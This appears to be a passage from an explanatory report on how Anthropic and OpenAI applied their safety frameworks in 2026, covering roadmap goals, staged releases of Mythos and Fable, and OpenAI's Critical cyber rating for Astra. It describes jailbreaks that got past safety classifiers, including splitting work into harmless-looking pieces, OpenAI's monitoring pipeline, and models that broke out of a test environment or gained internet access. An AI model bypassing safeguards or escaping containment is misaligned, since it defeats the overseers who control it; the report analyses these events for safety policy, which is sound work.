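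Anthropic also set a goal for Claude's Constitution, its public description of the character and principles it wants Claude to have. By 1 October 2026, the company was to keep the text up to date, check a representative sample of its training data against it, and assess Claude's alignment with the help of interpretability, which examines a model's internal workings. It promised to "thoroughly red-team" its arguments that Claude is aligned, probably by testing its methods on models deliberately trained to misbehave.

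Anthropic says it kept the public text current and included interpretability evidence in all recent system cards. It ran the check on training data, then stopped running it routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It tested its methods on misbehaving models, "though not as extensively as we had intended". On 19 October it retired the goal so that it could consider which goals work best for alignment.

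Dropping a check that finds nothing is a defensible way to save staff time, and Anthropic volunteered the information. But the check looked for egregious conflicts with the Constitution that Claude could detect, so a clean result is weak evidence about subtler problems. Outsiders can look for interpretability evidence in the system cards, but they can't inspect the training data or decide how much red-teaming would count as thorough. The shortfall Anthropic admitted was also in a part of the goal it had been confident about. In February it had "high confidence" in the parts of its alignment assessments that didn't involve interpretability, although it noted that its red-teaming had so far been limited.

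Anthropic had already loosened one of the goal's deadlines in July, in a change it logged as a clarification. It had originally promised to update the public Constitution within 90 days of relevant internal updates, but the 90 days now start when it deploys a model trained on the new text. If the company rewrote the Constitution in January and deployed the model in June, it would have until September to publish the new text, instead of April.

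The retired goal also contained the audit mentioned above. Anthropic promised to assess the alignment of any model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report before public release. For models used inside the company, the Responsible Scaling Officer "can (and usually will)" allow temporary use before the audit is finished. This was a weak release condition because Anthropic had to complete the audit but did not specify a result that would stop the release. The company still lists alignment assessments among its plans in the RSP and may well keep running them before launches. However, when it retired the goal, it expressly promised to keep only the part about updating the Constitution.

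### Goals that moved or are hard to miss

The security research projects, which Anthropic calls "moonshots", began on schedule. One was a small mock-up of how the company would work under extreme security, with isolated networks and tightly controlled buildings. Its first phase was an inventory of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines, due on 15 May. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed this phase to 30 September to free resources for company-wide security improvements. The company also said early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible in the next one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed".

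In October Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the project. It had completed the inventory and built prototype environments to measure how much the restrictions would slow people down, but it had not focused on physical security. The first phase arguably didn't require any physical controls, so the company may have disclosed a gap it could have left out. Anthropic also planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". This plan is more optimistic than its view in May, although isolating the systems that run finished models is probably easier than isolating a whole research company.

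The other project was a way to prove which model produced a given output. If attackers secretly altered a model, its outputs would no longer match the approved weights. Anthropic had a prototype running on its production systems by the deadline. During this work, it also began digitally signing all internal traffic between its models and other systems, which caught one rare, harmless fault.

Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious simply because it can't carry them out. The postponement in May doesn't clearly go against this, since the company said it had found a more valuable use for its resources, but a company can explain almost any missed deadline that way. A better test will come on 1 July 2027, when the security improvements that took precedence are due. Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of them, so people could still disagree about whether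 it met the goal.

The data retention goal was much easier to meet. Some customers have agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their data, which makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic promised to finish an internal report on the problem by 1 April and, within six weeks of finishing it, either publish a new goal or announce that there wouldn't be one. It finished the report on 29 March and announced on 5 May that it would set no new goal. It said that it was undertaking "a major project" on data retention for certain future models and that its internal processes would provide enough pressure. The announcement fulfilled Anthropic's promise and left the roadmap with no goal on data retention.

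Anthropic can meet the second half of such a goal just by making an announcement. The goal on the pace of AI development, due in January 2027, likewise requires Anthropic to publish a proposal or explain why it decided not to. The commitment on embedded evaluators is firmer. Anthropic has promised to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments can support these evaluators, including who should pay them, what access they need and how to protect their independence.

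### The promise that version 3 removed

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. This implied that the company would pause if its safeguards were not ready. In February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise and divided its safety measures into two lists, one of measures it plans to take regardless of what its competitors do and one of measures it thinks the whole industry should take.

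The lists differ most for AI that can automate research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a system make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security at roughly level 4 on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Anthropic's plan for itself has goals in place of a condition for going ahead. It plans to complete the main roadmap goals and publish Risk Reports on their status, with an outside review. It says it can't guarantee on its own how safe such advanced AI will be.

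According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic didn't weaken any existing protection, and it kept ASL-3 as a commitment that doesn't depend on competitors. It did change its starting point for future protections. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict requirements and could relax them if competitors were less careful. It now starts from looser requirements and will tighten them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

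The company's main reason was the risk of falling behind less careful competitors. In its February post Anthropic added three practical ones:

- The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials with real experiments took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.
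- Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as models crossed the thresholds, but they had moved slowly.
- Some of the stricter protections may be impossible for one company. RAND describes its highest security level, which should withstand the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to guarantee its own compliance. It rejected this option because that would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

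Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception. Williams and Freund found that the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception to cover a much more ordinary situation, in which a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

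Version 3 also removed a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, the company had to write a formal case explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said this was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, it dropped the threshold and kept a much higher one. The practical loss may be small, because Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and its Risk Reports cover similar topics. However, Anthropic's thresholds don't firmly bind it if it can remove them when its models come close.

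### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the higher threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic has revised the definition twice since. In April it clarified that AI progress itself must double, since researchers can become twice as productive without AI improving twice as fast.

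In the RSP's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). It must also be plausible that automated research caused much of the increase. Alternatively, Anthropic would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

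The July revision addressed the possibility that progress might hold steady only because AI tools made up for a slowdown elsewhere, such as in the supply of chips. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the trend might simply continue. This makes the threshold harder to reach, but it fits the company's stated aim of detecting the start of rapid self-improvement.

Other revisions had less to do with the roadmap. In April Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In May the company rewrote the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, which now depends on whether a model can replace rare human experts. In July it stopped guaranteeing fully unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with ordinary clearance and promised them to at least 200 employees instead. Version 3.4, from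 July, was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026.

In the roadmap, Anthropic says that AI could automate or dramatically accelerate research as soon as early 2027, and that the company expects to have accomplished most of its goals by then. In a stock-market filing of 10 November, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic determined that it had already met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, it said that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed an early warning threshold, though METR agreed that their catastrophic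 risks were low.

Anthropic had listed five pieces of work that it mostly expected to finish by this point. On 10 November, it said it had finished two of them, the security research projects and the policy proposals. A third was half done, with automated red-teaming complete and automated attack investigations unfinished. Anthropic had retired the goal on Claude's Constitution. It had not yet said that it had met its monitoring goal, which it calls "eyes on everything". That goal involves keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models.

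The monitoring goal matters especially for automated research, because models that do the research could also sabotage it. Its target date is 1 January 2027, about seven weeks after the filing. Anthropic isn't late, but it set the date assuming it had more time. Its plan for this threshold doesn't require it to stop development or delay a release until the monitoring is ready.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

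An appendix to the RSP describes situations in which Anthropic would delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Anthropic promises that it would then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that argument. Anthropic promises to match or exceed their level of protection, delaying its own models if necessary. It also promises a serious effort to adopt any competitor's safeguard that is much better than its own and no more expensive to implement, but it won't necessarily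 delay a model to do so.

These promises don't cover cases where a competitor is close behind and careless, or where Anthropic can't assess a competitor's safeguards. Anthropic says it rewrote the policy for this kind of race. Anthropic also decides whether the evidence about its competitors is clear or strong enough, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell. After the November filing, the first situation's condition about Anthropic's own models may already be met. Whether Anthropic has a clear lead depends partly on its competitors' unreleased models.

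If neither situation applies, Anthropic can go ahead even when it thinks the whole industry poses a high risk, but it must explain its reasons in a Risk Report. If its argument relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other developers' models, the board and the trust must approve the report.

### Support and criticism

Williams and Freund reacted badly to version 3 at first, mainly because of the dropped promise, but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to have paused under the old policy. Anthropic could have used the exception instead, but then it would have been tempted to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They also found the roadmap more informative than the old RSP, which referred to protections for a fourth safety level without clearly defining them or explaining how the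 company would achieve them. Outsiders can follow the roadmap's near-term goals because they have dates.

Critics object that Anthropic let people believe the promise was binding. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic failed to correct this impression, and they report that some people now trust its other commitments less. They also worry that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything like the roadmap. They argue that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation. Anthropic's July policy proposal and the two new policy goals partly address this criticism.

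Their most practical suggestion was that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for the roadmap goals. Less than three months after publishing the roadmap, the company postponed the mock research environment to use the resources for something else. Such a minimum would have made the postponement harder, or at least let outsiders see how much work the company was moving.

People also disagree about how much safety a list of achievable tasks can provide. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, argues that the company looks good to someone who thinks AI safety mainly requires competent work by people who care about it, but that the outlook is grim for everyone in the eyes of someone who thinks the problems go well beyond that. Most of the roadmap goals call for competent work, such as keeping better records and tightening security, so someone with the second view could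 accept all of Anthropic's verdicts on its goals and still think the company unprepared.

On 30 November 2026, nine months after removing the promise to pause, Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a halt to AI development itself "both infeasible and undesirable". The pause is evidence against the fear that Anthropic would never hold back a product without a binding promise. But the pause was voluntary, under a right Anthropic had expressly reserved in version 3.1 of the RSP, and the roadmap contains no goal that must be met before releases resume.

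## Claude Mythos Preview: release to selected organisations first

Companies held language models back on safety grounds before ChatGPT existed. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue a piece of text in fairly convincing prose, but published only a small version. It withheld the full model, more than ten times larger, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released bigger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse, and researchers had used the time to study how well people and software could spot machine-written text. They also learned that a company can't enforce such a delay alone, because in August two graduates of Brown University published a replica of the full-size model that they had trained themselves.

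### April: a model for defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model's programming skill made it better than all but the best human experts at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Within a few weeks Anthropic had used it to find thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

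A developer can repair such a flaw if they find it before an attacker uses it to break in. Anthropic therefore gave the model to defenders, through a project called Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and Apple, Cisco and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

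Members were to use the model for defensive work on their own systems and on open-source software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free usage. After that, they would pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of text) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. Partners agreed to share what they learned "to the extent they're able", and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The model card ran to 244 pages and, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, was the first Anthropic had published for a model it wasn't offering commercially.

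Anthropic said it eventually wanted all its users to have models of this class, but that it first had to develop safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". It planned to try them on a forthcoming Opus model that posed less risk. Anthropic published this release condition two months before the release it applied to but, as with Claude in Chrome, didn't say how reliable the blocking had to be.

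### June: general release with new safeguards

In early June Anthropic expanded Glasswing from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Glasswing members got the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. The public therefore got a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept off the market.

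The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which here means using Claude's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, the system passes it from Fable 5 to a weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Anthropic calls this switch a fallback or an intervention. It deliberately made the classifiers strict enough to flag some harmless requests, and reported interventions in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

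Anthropic also began keeping all traffic with these models for 30 days so that it could look for attacks spread over many requests. This is probably the "major project" on data retention that it mentioned in May, when it closed the related goal on its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Business customers gave up some privacy as a result. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned them that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" were now adjacent.

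The trial on a less dangerous model seems to have gone ahead. Anthropic's launch post says that Opus 4.6, which preceded Mythos Preview, had no safeguards that block cybersecurity requests, and it compares Fable 5's safeguards with those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Most of the evidence that the new safeguards were good enough came from people trying to break them. A bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak (one that unlocks a whole class of harmful requests) in more than 1,000 hours. Fable 5 also complied with none of the harmful requests that an outside tester made with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

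The UK's AI Security Institute, however, made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief first test. Anthropic disclosed this and launched anyway. It argued that nobody can prevent every jailbreak, and that it aimed to make them slow and laborious enough that they could be caught before people used them at scale. That is reasonable, but Anthropic had set no standard in April, so an outsider can't tell whether the Institute's result met that aim.

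Anthropic chose to block almost all biology requests until the classifiers were more precise, rather than hold back the launch. It later wrote that waiting would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The launch's dated stages concerned computing capacity. Subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra cost until 22 June, after which they would have to pay for usage until Anthropic had enough capacity to include it in subscriptions again.

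### The US government's order

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used national security export controls, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known use of its kind.

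The US government ordered the suspension, which was not a stage in Anthropic's release plan or a result of its safety framework. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the government's concern. The company complied but disagreed with the order, arguing that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said the same standard would require every leading developer to stop releasing models. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a legal process with clear rules and technical evidence.

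The concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers little they didn't already have. Anthropic ran those comparisons itself, though it says government researchers who tested its safeguards agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

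Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flagged more harmless programming requests. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Fortune reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Other developers couldn't test their own models against that criterion.

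The order changed how Anthropic prepares a release. The company promised the government early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. Anthropic did not promise to hold back a model that does badly in those tests.

### July to September: fewer interventions

Once Fable 5 was back, Anthropic set out which cybersecurity requests it wanted to block. These were prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk uses, such as penetration testing, which security professionals do legitimately but which resembles a real attack. Anthropic meant to allow debugging and other ordinary defensive work. As a safety margin, it also blocked many low-risk requests that could occasionally help an attacker, such as searching for flaws that other models can already find.

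Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards first. On 7 August its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that interventions on biology requests had fallen by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. Staff had rewritten the classifier's training rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained it. People could now ask Fable 5 about their symptoms or a laboratory result. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

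On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted organisations. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the safeguards would intervene 85 per cent less often on medical or biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60 per cent less often on cybersecurity. The 85 per cent figure had also appeared in August, but Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* now applied it only to harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. This matters because a fall in all biology interventions could include dangerous requests that had started to get through. The 60 per cent figure is the average reduction per session for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, compared with the previous safeguards on Fable 5.

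A fall in interventions can mean better targeting or less caution. Suppose a classifier intervenes 100 times, on 80 harmless requests and 20 dangerous ones. If Anthropic retrains it to recognise 60 of the harmless requests, interventions fall by 60 per cent and it still catches all 20 dangerous requests. If Anthropic simply makes it less sensitive, interventions might fall by the same amount because it lets through 48 harmless requests and 12 dangerous ones. A company can also lower the figure by changing its rules to allow some requests it used to block.

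Anthropic's cybersecurity figure reflects a change of rules as well as better targeting. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code, the form in which people write programs, for any user. It still won't look for flaws in compiled programs, the form that computers run, or develop exploits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that searching source code mostly helps defenders, because attackers often don't have it. This argument is weaker for open-source software, which attackers can read too, and Anthropic's own examples in April, OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux, are all open source. However, Glasswing members had already had almost five months to search that code.

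The new rules also permit much of what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do in June. According to Anthropic, the researchers essentially asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic offered this as a feature less than three months after the government had treated it as a reason to cut off every foreign user.

Whether Anthropic also became less cautious depends on how many dangerous requests the classifiers still catch. According to the system card, they caught essentially all the harmful cybersecurity requests in Anthropic's test set, and Fable 5.1 resisted an automated attacker about as well as Fable 5. Testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on the model without getting a complete working exploit from it alone. In four sessions they did get one by splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces and using a weaker model for the critical steps. Another firm,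 Gray Swan, tried to extract useful information on 200 harmful or borderline questions and succeeded with two, both borderline.

These results suggest that most of the interventions Anthropic removed were false alarms. They can't show whether the new rules are safe, because the test set doesn't count a request as harmful if the rules now allow it. There is less evidence on biology. In August Anthropic said only that it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and borderline research.

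Anthropic also had commercial reasons to reduce interventions. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Anthropic still kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5, because Fable 5.1 is better at cyberattacks, and its classifiers still block more defensive programming.

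Anthropic has continued to separate the public and restricted versions. On 6 October it expanded its verification programme for security professionals to three levels of access and began moving Glasswing members into one of them. In November it released Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of Mythos Preview's prices.

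### Arguments for and against restricted access

Restricting access to a model like Mythos Preview is useful if defenders repair software before attackers get an equally good model. There is some evidence that defenders used the time. Developers had fixed the flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux before Anthropic described them in April. By around the time of Fable 5's launch, Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, 1,094 of them confirmed as serious, according to Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm citing The Hacker News. A count of repairs would be better evidence, because a flaw remains a risk until someone fixes it and users install the update. Nine weeks is a short time to do both, especially in hospitals or power stations that can't easily shut down their computers.

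Defenders kept part of their advantage when Fable 5 came out, because its classifiers blocked public access to the most dangerous skills. They keep that advantage until someone breaks the classifiers or another developer offers the same skills without similar safeguards. Anthropic warned in April that such abilities would soon spread, and OpenAI was already working on Astra, which it later released in phases. Competitors can make a long delay pointless, as the GPT-2 replica did in 2019. That is a better reason to get the model to defenders quickly than to give it to everyone at once.

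Staged access should also reveal faults early. Through Glasswing, Anthropic could learn a good deal about what the model found, but less about the safeguards meant for the public, because Glasswing's members needed a version that would do the work those safeguards block. Some customers tried Fable 5 early, and testers spent thousands of hours attacking it, but the Amazon jailbreak still led to a government order within three days of general release. Releasing Fable 5 with its classifiers switched on to perhaps 10,000 people first might have exposed the problem before hundreds of millions had access.

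Cynics suspect that the restrictions were advertising. Improve the News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards* (2026) summarises their view that Anthropic spent two months calling Mythos too dangerous to release, then sold it to "anyone with a credit card" while preparing to offer shares to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also remarked on how quickly the company changed course.

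Classifiers made Fable 5 roughly equivalent to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, so the public didn't get the skill that Anthropic had warned about. The cynics' account leaves this out. The strict safeguards also annoyed paying customers, which a marketing campaign would normally try to avoid. But a reputation for dangerous capability probably did help sales, and $100 million in free usage is a good way to win large customers as well as to repair software. Anthropic may have had both safety and commercial motives.

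The choice of partners raises a question of fairness, because Anthropic first gave a powerful security tool to some of the world's richest companies while a small firm or a foreign hospital had to wait. In Anthropic's defence, open-source maintainers could also apply for access, and these companies and the Linux Foundation maintain software that almost everyone uses, so their repairs also protect people who never had access to the model. But those repairs don't cover software that a small firm has written for itself.

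Since September, Anthropic has also given any business on its Enterprise plan limited access to Mythos 5.1 through Claude Security, which uses the model to look for flaws in the customer's code and suggest repairs for a person to review. When the model launched that month, only a set of American organisations could use it directly, although Glasswing had included members in more than 15 countries before the government's order. Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit foreign partners again.

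## GPT-6 Astra: a release slowed at a capability threshold

Four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI had to decide what to do with its upcoming model Astra, which was unusually good at breaking into computers. Anthropic had written its release condition specifically for Mythos Preview, while OpenAI already had a general rule, published in April 2025. Astra was the first model to reach that rule's highest level.

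### What the rule requires

The rule is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's safety framework. It covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each, a model reaches the High threshold if it makes existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

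A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't know about) in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks that exploit them. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI won't release a model at High "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". At Critical, the condition also applies during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model. In April 2025 the company had not worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, so it promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified them.

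Staff first test what the model can do with its refusals largely switched off and report the results. A second report describes the safeguards, how well they work and what risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI doesn't define "sufficiently minimized" risk with a number.

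The 2023 version of OpenAI's safety framework allowed release only if a model's risk score, with safeguards in place, was "medium" or lower. The 2025 version drops the lower levels, and OpenAI now grades a model's ability and judges separately whether the safeguards are good enough. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would now consider releasing "high risk" models, having previously ruled out anything above medium. That makes the change sound larger than it was, because the old score already took safeguards into account. But "medium" was a defined level, whereas the company now has to argue each time about what is sufficient.

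The updated framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the competitor has done and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer and share information to prove it.

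Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that none of its safety promises were "carved in stone". The conditions make the clause narrower than these comments suggest, and the duty to announce any change is valuable. However, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A careless competitor could therefore lead the group to accept weaker safeguards in an ordinary review, and OpenAI wouldn't have to announce it.

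### From the first warning to the release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

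Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider slowdown. For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued.

The company had also extended its automated monitoring to far more of its research. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough systems. If those systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models being monitored.

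The large training run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and said its safeguards were sufficient for release. On 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, it began a phased release of the model as GPT-6 Astra. Ruberry's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that only businesses could use it at first.

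We can't tell from the 27 days how long the safety work delayed Astra, because we have no planned release date to compare with the actual one. Axios reported in August that the release date was unclear. The delay could have been a few days or several months.

A second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models, but it kept launching products. It released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September, and launched its dots agents, which run on Astra, a week later. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, since the problem was in the research environment and these products used existing models. But it shows that OpenAI can pause training for a couple of weeks without interrupting its product releases.

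### What the press reported differently

Some reporting in August made stronger claims than OpenAI had. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, wrote on 18 August that the company had determined Astra posed a Critical risk. OpenAI's post that day mentioned only "preliminary evidence", and the company confirmed the rating two weeks later.

Several outlets also applied the 20 per cent figure more broadly than OpenAI did. Forlini described an extra 20 per cent burden on aspects of training, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* referred to a 20 per cent increase in computing overhead during development. OpenAI's estimate covers only the inference it monitors (inference means running a model, as opposed to updating it). If developing a model takes 100 units of computing power, and 30 go on monitored inference,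 the monitoring adds 6 units rather than 20.

The accounts also differ on why OpenAI paused, which affects how much credit the framework deserves. Axios reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Forlini linked the two-week pause to a security incident in July, in which other OpenAI models broke out of a test environment. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident, but wrote in its September post that it had paused training for two weeks after the incident to harden its systems.

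The two-week pause therefore seems to have resulted more from the incident than from the threshold. A capability threshold is supposed to make a company act before something goes wrong, but in this case something had already gone wrong with a less capable model. The August warning about Astra did lead OpenAI to extend monitoring from training and tests to every use of Astra with tools, encrypt saved copies of the model, and apply its strictest security requirements to all work with it.

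Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns. It may be the first case of slowed development, but Anthropic had already withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April for the same reason.

### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two attacks on widely used software. Specialists gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on the computer running it. The specialists noticed that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours.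 In the second attack, Astra started from an ordinary user account and took over a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

Astra also scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks. OpenAI distrusted this result because some of the flaws may have been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one it had memorised. OpenAI then built a version of the test from flaws published after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, and also found and used two zero-days.

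OpenAI had some grounds for rating Astra below the Critical threshold. Astra solved 86 of the security firm Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The definition of Critical also calls for attacks on "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's own specialists described two.

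OpenAI chose the stricter rating. Its rule gives a company less incentive to avoid declaring a threshold crossed, a problem Anthropic had complained about, because the company can rate a model Critical and still release it within a month. Companies will probably rate their models more honestly as a result, but the threshold will also do less to slow releases.

### The case for releasing it

OpenAI had to deal with two dangers: people could use Astra for attacks, and Astra could take harmful actions that nobody had asked for.

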